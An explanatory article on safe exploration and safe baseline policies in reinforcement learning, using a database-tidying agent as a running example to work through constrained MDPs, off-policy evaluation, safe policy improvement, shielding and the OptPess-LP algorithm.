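# Safe exploration and safe baseline policies for learning agents that act through tools

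## What problem does a safe baseline policy solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training is usually divided into episodes, each with a start and an end, such as a game of chess. Over many episodes, the agent adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward per episode.

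No teacher tells the agent which action is best, so it has to explore by trying actions that look worse than the current best, or that it knows little about, to learn what they do. One common method, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability epsilon. Another, R-max, treats every untried action as excellent until experience shows otherwise. Both suit a video game, where a bad move loses some points and the game starts again.

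Random exploration methods suit a company's customer database much less well. Take as a running example an agent that tidies such a database using four tools (outside programs that it can call): one reads a record, one updates it, one deletes it and one sends email. Suppose an episode is a night's work of fifty tool calls, and epsilon, the chance that any given call is random, is 1 percent. The agent then makes a random call every second night on average, and if it picks evenly among the four tools, it deletes a random record about once in eight nights. Some of those records won't be missed, but others may hold the only copy of a customer's contract, and if there is no backup, the agent can't recover them however much it learns later.

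*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems. Its example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. When an agent explores, it takes the actions whose consequences it understands least, and outside toy environments some of those consequences destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. The paper adds that more sophisticated exploration may be even worse, because an agent that follows a bad plan coherently over many steps can do more damage than one that makes scattered random moves.

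Engineers often prevent dangerous exploration by hard-coding safeguards. A learning helicopter can be programmed to override its policy and gain altitude whenever it comes too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues agree that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubt that it can work for an agent running a power grid, which could fail in too many ways to list. Two of the alternatives they sketch rely on a policy that people already trust. In one, expert demonstrations supply a baseline policy, and the learner explores only a limited distance from it. In the other, the learner can take any action from which a trusted policy could still recover, so a helicopter may dive if the trusted policy can pull out in time.

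An agent almost necessarily needs some prior knowledge to explore safely, because without any it can discover that an action is unsafe only by taking it, as Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They also distinguish safe exploration, in which every policy the agent uses while learning must be safe, from the wider field of safe reinforcement learning, much of which considers only the final policy. The prior knowledge could be a rough model of the environment or a policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that earns less reward than it could. They consider mediocre performance tolerable during learning, but not safety violations.

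A baseline policy is the policy that the learner starts from and can fall back on, and that its operators believe meets the safety constraints. The database agent's baseline never deletes anything. It reads a record and, if the record looks stale, archives it by updating a status field and notifies the owner by email. As a result, the database stays cluttered and owners get a lot of email.

### Budget, feasible set and slack

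To say what "meets the safety constraints" means, most of the literature uses the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Alongside the reward $r$, each step carries a safety cost $c$, a number charged for unsafe steps and kept in a separate account. For an episode of $H$ steps, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

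$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le d .$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$, and $d$ is the budget, the largest expected total safety cost allowed in an episode. The policies that satisfy the inequality make up the feasible set. In the example, the safety cost is 1 for each call that destroys a record somebody still needs or sends a customer's details to the wrong person, and 0 for every other call. The budget is 1 per night.

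Reward and cost are kept in separate accounts because subtracting a penalty from the reward is unreliable. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) notes that a penalty needs tuning and does not guarantee that the constraint holds. In the database example, if deleting a stale record earns 3 points more than archiving it, and destroying a needed one incurs a penalty of 20, deletion scores higher whenever fewer than 15 in 100 of the stale-looking records are needed. If 10 in 100 are needed and the agent deletes forty records a night, it destroys four needed ones on average, which is four times the budget, and its penalised reward still goes up. Many algorithms raise the penalty whenever the measured cost exceeds the budget. That can eventually lead to a feasible policy, but only after the agent has exceeded the budget.

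The baseline also does some harm. Suppose that on one night in five it sends a single notice to an outdated address and a stranger reads it. The baseline then makes an average of 0.2 harmful calls a night, which is 0.8 below the budget. This difference is the slack, the room available for exploration. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin each evening to choose between the baseline and a policy about which it knows nothing. At worst, all fifty of the unknown policy's calls do harm. The nightly average then stays within the budget as long as the unknown policy runs on no more than 1.6 percent of nights, or about one in sixty. With no slack, the agent could never run it. Real methods do much better than a coin toss because they learn which untried actions resemble known ones.

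*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in the setting it studies, having a safe baseline policy rather than only knowing that one exists improves the guarantee from a limited overrun of the safety budget to none. The agent begins without knowing how its environment works, what earns reward or what incurs safety cost. Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees let the total overrun grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. If the agent has a policy with positive slack and knows its cost, it can keep every episode's policy within the budget, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Its regret (the total reward lost during learning compared with the best feasible policy) still grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, though faster when the slack is small.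 If the agent knows only that such a policy exists and what it would cost, some overrun may occur, but the total stays below a fixed limit however long learning lasts.

### What the budget leaves open

The budget caps only the average cost, so individual episodes can still exceed it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven ways of writing a safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and three kinds matter most here. The budget above is an average constraint, which requires the total safety cost, averaged over episodes, to stay within a limit. An every-step constraint requires the safety cost of each action to stay below a threshold with certainty. A chance constraint caps the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode.

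Suppose the database agent has learned a "purge" policy. On 99 nights out of 100 it tidies the database without error. On the remaining night it misreads a date field and deletes forty records that people need. The expected safety cost is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, which is below the budget of 1, so the purge policy is in the feasible set even though it violates an every-step constraint forty times on the bad night.

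| Policy | Expected cost per night | Nights with an unsafe call | Average cost at most 1? | No unsafe call ever? | Unsafe call on at most 5% of nights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one stray notice every fifth night | 0.2 | 20% | yes | no | no |
| Purge: forty needed records lost on one night in a hundred | 0.4 | 1% | yes | no | yes |

In the last column, the purge policy meets the chance constraint and the harmless-looking baseline fails it, because a chance constraint counts a night with one stray email the same as a night with forty lost records. The average constraint accounts for the size of the harm, but ninety-nine quiet nights can offset a ruinous one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers a stricter form of the budget, which requires the total cost to stay under the cap in every episode. With the cap at 1, the baseline passes and the purge policy fails,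 which is probably the result the company would want. Another option, from Kushwaha and colleagues' survey, is to cap the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. For the purge policy, the worst 1 percent have an average cost of 40. A baseline is therefore safe only with respect to a stated constraint, and the choice of constraint can reverse the ranking of two policies.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can also enforce a limit on the probability of any unsafe step, though it may be stricter than necessary. This works because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer who wants unsafe steps on at most 5 percent of nights can therefore assign each one a cost of 1 and set the budget at 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this principle and stresses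 that meeting the budget guarantees the chance constraint, but not the reverse. The purge policy, for example, meets the 5 percent chance constraint, but its 0.4 expected unsafe steps are eight times what the budget permits. The extra strictness looks like a benefit here, but in other cases it would rule out useful policies for no gain.

"With high probability" also has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with the first. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the probability concerns the agent's knowledge. There is a small chance that unlucky data mislead the agent about the costs; otherwise, every policy it runs is within the budget. But the budget caps only the average cost, so a purge policy with an expected cost of 0.4 would not violate it. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, object to guarantees in expectation because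 a single violation can be enough to cause damage. They prove instead that, with high probability, no step is ever unsafe. This result needs stronger assumptions, including that the agent already knows where each of its actions leads.

### Policies, states and the word "baseline"

Murali and colleagues' guarantee concerns a safe set of states, which differs from the feasible set of policies. In their example, a Mars rover must collect samples on terrain it has never seen. It starts in a few places known to be safe and adds a new place only when nearby measurements imply that the ground there is safe and the rover can reach it and return without leaving safe ground. Yang and colleagues use a related notion, the feasible zone, which consists of state-action pairs from which the agent can keep acting safely forever. Despite its name, the feasible zone is also a region to stay in rather than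 a set of policies.

If a safe set of states excludes everything the safety cost is meant to count, an agent that never leaves the set incurs no cost, so its policy is feasible under any budget. But a feasible policy can still leave the safe set. The purge policy, for example, is feasible but occasionally puts the database in an unrecoverable state.

The word "baseline" also has several meanings. In reports of experiments it usually means a rival method that the new one has to beat, as when Wendl and colleagues write that their algorithm outperforms "the baselines". In work on side effects, which are changes in the world that the task did not require, it can mean the state of affairs against which those changes are measured. Amodei and colleagues use "baseline policy" in this sense for a hypothetical policy of doing nothing, which they note is hard to define, because an agent that suddenly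 stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Here "baseline" always means the policy that the agent starts from and falls back on, and "reference outcome" means the standard for measuring side effects. If the agent had done nothing, every record in the database would have stayed where it was, so each record that the baseline archives is a departure from the reference outcome.

Amodei and colleagues class safe exploration as a problem that arises when the designer has specified the right objective but the agent still knows too little. They class side effects as a problem with the objective itself, which leaves something out. A baseline policy helps compensate for the agent's lack of knowledge, but it is much less clear whether it also helps when the objective is incomplete.

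Three questions remain. First, an agent that only archives and notifies will never do the job well, so how can it improve on its baseline without leaving the feasible set along the way? Second, the theory was developed largely around robots, vehicles and grid worlds, so how much of it still holds when the actions are calls to a database or a mail server, and some of them, like sending an email, can't be undone? Third, what can an operator do when the baseline policy is less safe than everyone believed? For example, archiving a record might also stop a customer's automatic refunds, an effect to which no one assigned a safety cost.

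## Where does a safe baseline come from, and how is it known to be safe?

To guarantee no overrun, Liu, Zhou and colleagues assume that the agent already has a safe baseline policy and knows its safety cost. An engineer can write this policy as rules, or the agent can learn it by copying people, training cautiously on old records, or training in a simulator. The evidence that the policy is safe depends on its source.

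### Four sources of a baseline

The database agent's baseline is a hand-written controller, a fixed set of rules that an engineer programmed. Many organisations already have something similar. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, treat the baseline as the strategy that a company, hospital or investor currently uses. In an experiment on trading energy with a battery, they build a simple baseline by modelling prices with three levels instead of ten. An engineer can check part of a baseline's safety by reading its code. The database agent's rules never call the delete tool, so nothing in a record can make the agent delete it. But the code doesn't show whether a customer's address is out of date, so the engineer has to estimate the rate of stray emails from experience.

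Sometimes people supervise the data collection and nobody has written down the policy they follow. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management as examples. The simplest estimate of such a policy is a frequency: if clerks archived 30 of 100 similar records, the estimated policy archives such a record with probability 0.3. Simão and colleagues prove that a learner can start from an estimate and still have a guarantee relative to the people's true policy. The safety claim then depends on the clerks' track record and on how closely the estimate matches what they did. The estimate is least accurate in rare situations, where the log may hold only two or three examples. It also fails if the clerks used information that the log lacks, such as a phone call to the customer.

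An agent can also train on recorded data without acting, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The danger is that it picks actions the records barely cover. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that the agent must extrapolate to estimate the value of such actions. Because the algorithm computes each state's value from the estimated values of later states, one bad estimate can spread to many states. Pessimistic methods counter this by lowering the estimated values of poorly covered actions or by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. For a safety constraint, the agent needs a pessimistic estimate of the safety cost, which is the highest cost consistent with the data.

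The fourth source is a simulator whose error has a known limit. Wendl and colleagues treat it like recorded data, using either source to define a set of plausible models of the environment. With data, the set contains every model that fits the records well enough, and with a simulator, it contains every model within a stated distance of the simulator. Their safety proof assumes that the baseline stays within the budget in every model in the set, so "known to be safe" means "safe if the real environment is in the set". Statistics can make that very likely for recorded data, given some assumptions about how smoothly the environment behaves, but with a simulator, somebody has to vouch for the stated distance.

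Even a small simulator error can matter a great deal over a long task. Petrik and colleagues consider an agent that trusts its simulator completely and adopts the best policy for it. They bound the reward that this policy loses, compared with the best policy for the real environment, by

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; e_{\max}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. The error $e_{\max}$ is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the simulated and true probabilities of what happens next. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy's total discounted reward can exceed 20, yet an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 7.6. Petrik and colleagues warn that such a policy may do worse than the baseline it replaces.

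### How much a clean record proves

Whatever its source, a baseline becomes more credible as it runs without incident. Suppose it has completed $n$ runs without a failure, and each run fails independently with the same unknown probability $p$. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident, a tester rules out every value of $p$ that would have made a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The borderline value satisfies

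$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \quad\text{and}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At fifty tool calls a night, the database agent needs 600 nights if each call counts as a run, or 82 years if each night counts as one. A single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$ and the number of runs required to about 47,000.

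Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a learner that makes a million calls can expect 100 failures. To reduce the expected number to one, the rate would have to be 1 in a million, and demonstrating that takes three million calls without a failure.

The rule also assumes that failures are independent and that the future resembles the past. Both assumptions may not hold for the database agent. One faulty import of addresses could misdirect fifty emails in a night, and a redesign of the database could make years of clean records irrelevant. The count includes only the failures that somebody noticed, and it starts again when the agent changes its policy, because the record covers only the policy that produced it.

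An average constraint needs a different calculation because it allows some failures. Suppose the log shows an average of 0.2 harmful calls a night, never more than one on any night, and the operators want 95 percent confidence that the true average is below the budget of 1. In principle, all fifty calls on some future night could do harm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound that uses only this range, requires about 5,850 nights of data. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses how little the nightly totals have varied, and it requires about 570. No method could work with many fewer than 190. If all fifty calls did harm on just 1.6 percent of nights, that would use up the slack between 0.2 and 1, and by the $3/n$ rule it takes nearly 190 nights without such a night to rule that out. Operators who say they know their baseline's slack therefore need either months of records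 or an argument from the code that the worst nights can't happen.

### Judging a new policy from the old policy's logs

Giving every new policy 30,000 live runs would defeat the purpose, because the test itself could do the harm. Off-policy evaluation instead uses logs from one policy to estimate how another would perform. The usual technique, importance sampling, gives each logged episode a weight according to how much more or less likely the new policy was to produce it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, write the estimate from a single episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps as

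$$\hat{\rho} = R(\tau)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the episode's total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the old policy archived a certain kind of record 20 percent of the time and the new one would do so 40 percent of the time, an episode with one such step counts double. The average over many episodes approaches the new policy's true expected reward. Nobody needs a model of the environment, because its own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out.

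Because the ratios multiply, a single episode can get a very large weight. Thomas and colleagues tested a version of the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and limited episodes to 20 steps. An episode's weighted reward could in theory have reached about 2.5 billion, although the largest among 100,000 episodes was around 316. The average was 0.191, and the true value must lie between 0 and 1. From these data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent lower bound of −5,831,000, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gives −129,703. Thomas and colleagues cap each weighted reward at a threshold, which they choose using a twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. Their bound is 0.154, which is close enough to 0.191 to be useful.

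They also tested the method on online advertising, using a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a large company's website. The existing policy got about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With logs of two million visitors, the method showed with 95 percent confidence that the new policy would get at least 0.077, barely more than the existing policy. With five million, this lower bound rose to 0.0803. The website could collect that much data in a few weeks at most because it had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but the database agent never could because it runs only one episode a night.

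Off-policy evaluation also cannot account for actions that the old policy never takes. Thomas and colleagues show that when the new policy uses such actions, the estimate is too low on average. This error is cautious when estimating reward but dangerous when estimating a safety cost. Suppose the baseline archives ten stale-looking records a night, and a new policy deletes each one with probability 10 percent and otherwise archives it. The new policy gets through a night without deleting anything $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, of the time, so every logged night receives a weight of 0.35. The estimated safety cost is then 0.35 times the baseline's 0.2, or 0.07 harmful calls a night, and the new policy appears almost three times safer than the baseline.

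A simple way to make the estimate cautious again is to measure the harm avoided rather than the harm done. Each night's score is the number of its fifty calls that did no harm. Because the log has no examples of nights with a deletion, the 65 percent of nights that include one count as if every call had done harm, and the estimate rises to about 33 harmful calls a night. This greatly overstates the harm from most deletion policies, but it will not mislead anyone into approving one.

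### Improving on the baseline before trying anything new

Safe policy improvement uses recorded data to find a policy that is very likely to earn at least as much reward as the baseline, or at most a small stated amount less. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh do this with off-policy evaluation. The user sets a minimum acceptable reward, usually the baseline's own, and a permitted error rate, such as 5 percent. The algorithm uses one fifth of the logged episodes to choose the most promising policy, then tests it once on the other four fifths. If the lower bound on the policy's reward reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use.

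The split matters because each test has its own chance of passing a bad policy. With two candidates and a 5 percent error rate, the chance of approving a bad one can reach 10 percent, and a search through thousands would probably find one that passes by luck. In the mountain-car experiments, the strictest version of the algorithm found safe improvements with 900 episodes, and versions that make further statistical assumptions needed fewer. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy in less than 0.6 percent of the mountain-car trials and never in the other two test problems. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees become approximate if the environment changes over time.

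Petrik and colleagues object that a test of this kind must either adopt the new policy everywhere or keep the baseline everywhere. They also consider the usual comparison too strict when the uncertainty affects both policies alike. In their example, the engineers understand one state well and another badly. Both policies do the same thing in the badly understood state, where the result is either +10 or −10. In the other state, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline. The new policy's total is therefore 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. A test that compares the new policy's worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (10) rejects the new policy, even though it earns 1 more than the baseline whichever result occurs.

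Their alternative compares the two policies within each plausible model $\xi$ and looks for the policy with the best worst-case difference:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\xi}\,\big[\rho(\pi,\xi) - \rho(\pi_{\text{base}},\xi)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is expected total reward. Petrik and colleagues call this minimising regret against the baseline, although regret usually compares a policy with the best feasible one. The baseline itself always scores zero, so the solution can never be worse than the baseline as long as the true environment is among the plausible models. In the example, the new policy scores 1 and passes.

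The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that assumes the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) finds this assumption very restrictive. If the baseline has even a small chance of taking each action, the shortcut assumes that the effects of all actions are known exactly, and the method becomes ordinary learning with no protection.

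### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues' method counts how often each action appears in the data in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

The table applies this rule to one kind of stale record, with a threshold of 15. The values and probabilities in the first four rows come from Laroche and colleagues. The action names, counts and last row adapt their example to the database agent, with a baseline that chooses at random among several actions.

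| Action | Estimated value | Times seen | Baseline probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag for review | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Email the owner | 2 | 24 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Archive | 3 | 18 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Merge with a newer record | 4 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Delete | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flagging, merging and deleting all have counts below 15, so they keep their baseline probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The remaining 0.7 could go to emailing or archiving, and archiving gets all of it because its estimated value is higher. The average estimated value rises from 2.6 to 3.0. An ordinary learner would merge every time, for an estimated value of 4, based on only twelve examples. The algorithm then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

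A looser variant lets the new policy take a poorly documented action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. In the table, the new policy would never flag and would archive with probability 0.8. This variant has no proven guarantee, but it did better in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

The main experiment ran 100,000 times in a 25-cell maze, where the baseline earned 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, at times even from very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large dataset still held only one or two examples of them, and the learner favored those that happened to turn out well. The looser variant of bootstrapping earned more than the baseline even in the worst 1 percent of runs. In a simulated helicopter task with a neural network,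 ordinary learning did worse than the baseline on average, while bootstrapping with a threshold of 8 or more did better than the baseline even in the worst tenth of runs.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits, with high probability, how much less the new policy earns than the baseline, and this permitted loss shrinks as the threshold rises. With a threshold of 20 (one of the values in the maze experiments), a discount factor of 0.95 and 95 percent confidence, the permitted loss is well over 100, but no policy in the maze can earn more than 1. A useful limit would require millions of examples of each action that the new policy takes more often than the baseline does. At practical thresholds, the evidence that bootstrapping is safe therefore comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

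### Recent attempts to need less data

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the data requirement by pooling examples across states. On a slippery grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell, so a slip in one cell is evidence about all the others. Over 1,024 repetitions, pooling cut the data that bootstrapping needed by a factor of more than 100 in a grid world and in a game of rock-paper-scissors. However, pooling also means that a wrong estimate affects many states. In three of the environments, some runs ended up below the baseline, and pooling made these shortfalls worse.

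All of them were within the permitted loss, but that limit is easy to meet. In the 20-round rock-paper-scissors game, the permitted loss was about 41 with a threshold of 200 and 19 with a threshold of 1,000. If each round is worth at most one point either way, the scores of two policies can differ by at most 40, so any policy would meet the limit of about 41.

In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the learner can decline to choose where it is unsure, and the baseline chooses instead. A statistical test then determines whether the combined policy is good enough to adopt. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 percent of the time, as intended.

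Counting works only when states recur, which they rarely do for an agent that reads free text. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, judges that safe policy improvement works in small, offline problems but needs too much data and does not scale to general ones. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) partly addresses this by replacing counts with a neural network that learns to predict the environment, and by allowing only small changes from the current policy. Its algorithm matched or exceeded PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on 57 Atari games. Unlike the methods above, it learns while acting, and its theory covers steady improvement in reward rather than limits on harm.

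### Earning as much as the baseline is not the same as being as safe

In all of this work, an improvement counts as "safe" if it probably earns about as much reward as the baseline or more, whatever its safety cost. Suppose a new policy for the database agent stops checking addresses before it sends notices. It saves time, tidies more records and earns more reward. With enough data, any of these methods could approve it, even if it also sends two notices a night to strangers, which is twice the budget for safety cost.

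One remedy is to run the test twice, once on reward and once on the harm avoided, and to adopt a policy only if it passes both. The second test still can't detect disasters that happen at rates well below $3/n$. A policy that ruins the database one night in a hundred, on average, has a 37 percent chance of showing no failures in a hundred nights of logs.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that baseline bootstrapping assumes the baseline is safe and does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe. They add a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the learner can choose them. From the recorded data, they calculate a range for the probability of each possible outcome of each action. They then assume the worst values in those ranges and calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state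 before the goal if the agent acts as cautiously as possible after that action. The shield blocks the action if this chance exceeds a limit. It also filters the baseline, dividing the probability of any blocked action equally among the permitted ones.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four problems, with 1,000 repetitions of each. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest problem, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In randomly generated environments, where many actions carry some risk of ending in a trap, the shielded policies still reached unsafe states when they had little data.

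The shield checks each action separately, without counting the risks the agent has already taken. With a limit of 1 percent per action, fifty risky steps in a row could add up to a 39 percent chance of disaster. The method also requires people to list the unsafe states in advance and to know which outcomes each action can have, though not how likely they are. For the database agent, they would have to say which records must never disappear.

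An action with no examples in the data gets the widest possible range, so the shield blocks it if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. Baseline bootstrapping keeps the probability of deletion at zero, no matter how many years of logs accumulate. Some stale records may be safe to delete, but an agent that learns only from its baseline's logs cannot find out which.

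## How can a learner try new policies without leaving the feasible set?

The database agent has to delete some stale records to find out which are safe to delete. A constraint on the average number of harmful calls allows this. If the budget is 1 harmful call a night and the baseline policy averages 0.2, the agent has a slack of 0.8 for experiments. But it has to stay within the budget from the first night, before it knows how much harm its experiments do.

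Most algorithms that explore while staying in the feasible set combine optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of harm. When the agent has little data on an action, the algorithm uses the highest reward consistent with the data, which encourages the agent to try the action. It also uses the greatest harm consistent with the data, which limits how often the agent can try it. Both estimates approach the true values as the agent collects more data.

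### OptPess-LP step by step

OptPess-LP is the algorithm with which Liu and colleagues proved that an agent with a safe baseline can avoid every overrun. It works on problems small enough to write out as a table, with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps in an episode and $K$ episodes in all. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the environment from counts. If the agent has taken an action 100 times in some state and 30 of those times ended up in a certain next state, the estimated probability is 0.3. Average observed rewards and costs supply the other estimates.
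2. It computes a confidence term for each state, action and step, $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has been there (or 1 if it never has) and $Z = \ln(16S^2AHK/\delta)$. The designer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails.
3. It adds $(1+HS)\beta$ to the estimated cost of each step, which gives the pessimistic cost.
4. It adds up the baseline's pessimistic cost over an episode. Until this falls below the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the budget (0.6 in the example), the agent runs only the baseline.
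5. After that, it considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

For example, in a problem with 5 states, 3 actions, 5 steps per episode, 10 million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, $Z$ is 27.8. The algorithm adds $26\sqrt{27.8}$, or about 137, to the cost of an action the agent has never taken, although no real step can cost more than 1. When the agent first leaves the baseline-only phase, it has 0.4 left in its budget, so it can include the untried action in about one episode in 340. After a hundred trials, the added cost is a tenth as large, so the agent can take the action about ten times as often.

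### Why the guarantee holds

The theorem has two parts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that the agent runs is within the budget, and the total regret is at most of the order

$$\frac{H^3}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^3AK} \;+\; \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min(\Delta,\Delta^2)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the slack, and constants and logarithms are left out. The first term grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes only double it, and the average loss per episode halves.

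$Z$ is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate stays within $\beta$ of the true value throughout learning. When this holds, the estimated cost of a step is too low by at most $\beta$. The estimated probability of each of the $S$ next states is also off by at most $\beta$, and the total cost over the rest of the episode is at most $H$, so errors in the transition probabilities can lower the estimated cost by at most $HS\beta$. The two errors total at most $(1+HS)\beta$, which is the amount the algorithm adds. A policy's pessimistic cost is therefore never below its true cost, so any policy that passes the test is feasible.

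The best feasible policy may fail the pessimistic test, which complicates the regret proof. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a mixture that tosses a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the best policy and the baseline. With enough weight on the baseline, the mixture passes the test. It earns less than the best policy, so the algorithm adds a reward bonus large enough that the mixture's optimistic reward is at least the best policy's true reward. The agent picks a policy whose optimistic reward is at least as high as the mixture's, so its loss in an episode is at most the gap between the chosen policy's optimistic and true rewards. That gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the sum $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + 1/\sqrt{3} + \dots$ over $K$ terms is about $2\sqrt{K}$.

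### The price of slack

With a budget of 1 and a baseline cost of 0.2, the slack $\Delta$ is 0.8, and the factor $1/\Delta$ in the leading term of the regret bound is 1.25. With a baseline cost of 0.9, the slack is 0.1 and the factor is 10, so the leading term is eight times as large. The factor arises because the mixture must put more weight on the baseline when the slack is small, and the reward bonus must grow to compensate. In the small example, the bonus is $676\beta$ with a slack of 0.8 and $5{,}226\beta$ with a slack of 0.1.

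The bound is of little use when the slack is 0.1. Over 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, its leading term is 77 million, but an agent that never earned anything would lose at most 50 million. With a slack of 0.8, the leading term is 9.6 million.

Liu and colleagues show that an upper bound on the baseline's cost is enough when the exact cost is unknown, but the learner can then use only the slack that the operators can prove. With the 570 nights of logs from the earlier calculation, the database agent's operators could show only that the baseline's cost is below 1, which leaves no slack. By the same inequality, they would need about 1,170 nights to show that the cost is below 0.6. The learner could then use a slack of 0.4, half of the baseline's true slack.

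### How long the agent waits

The baseline-only phase is finite, but it can be very long. Suppose that in the small example the baseline always follows the same path, so that it meets one state at each step, and that the estimated costs are accurate. After $N$ episodes its pessimistic cost is 0.2 plus five steps' worth of added caution. The phase ends when

$$0.2 + 5 \times 26 \times \sqrt{27.8/N} < 0.6, \quad\text{so}\quad N > 325^2 \times 27.8 \approx 2.94 \text{ million}.$$

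The agent spends about 2.9 million of its 10 million episodes repeating the baseline, which would take about 8,000 years at one episode a night. If the baseline instead spreads its visits evenly over the five states, each count grows a fifth as fast, and the agent has to repeat the baseline for 14.7 million episodes, more than it has. With a baseline cost of 0.9, the gap to the midpoint shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05, and even the baseline with a single path has to be repeated for 64 times as long, or about 188 million episodes.

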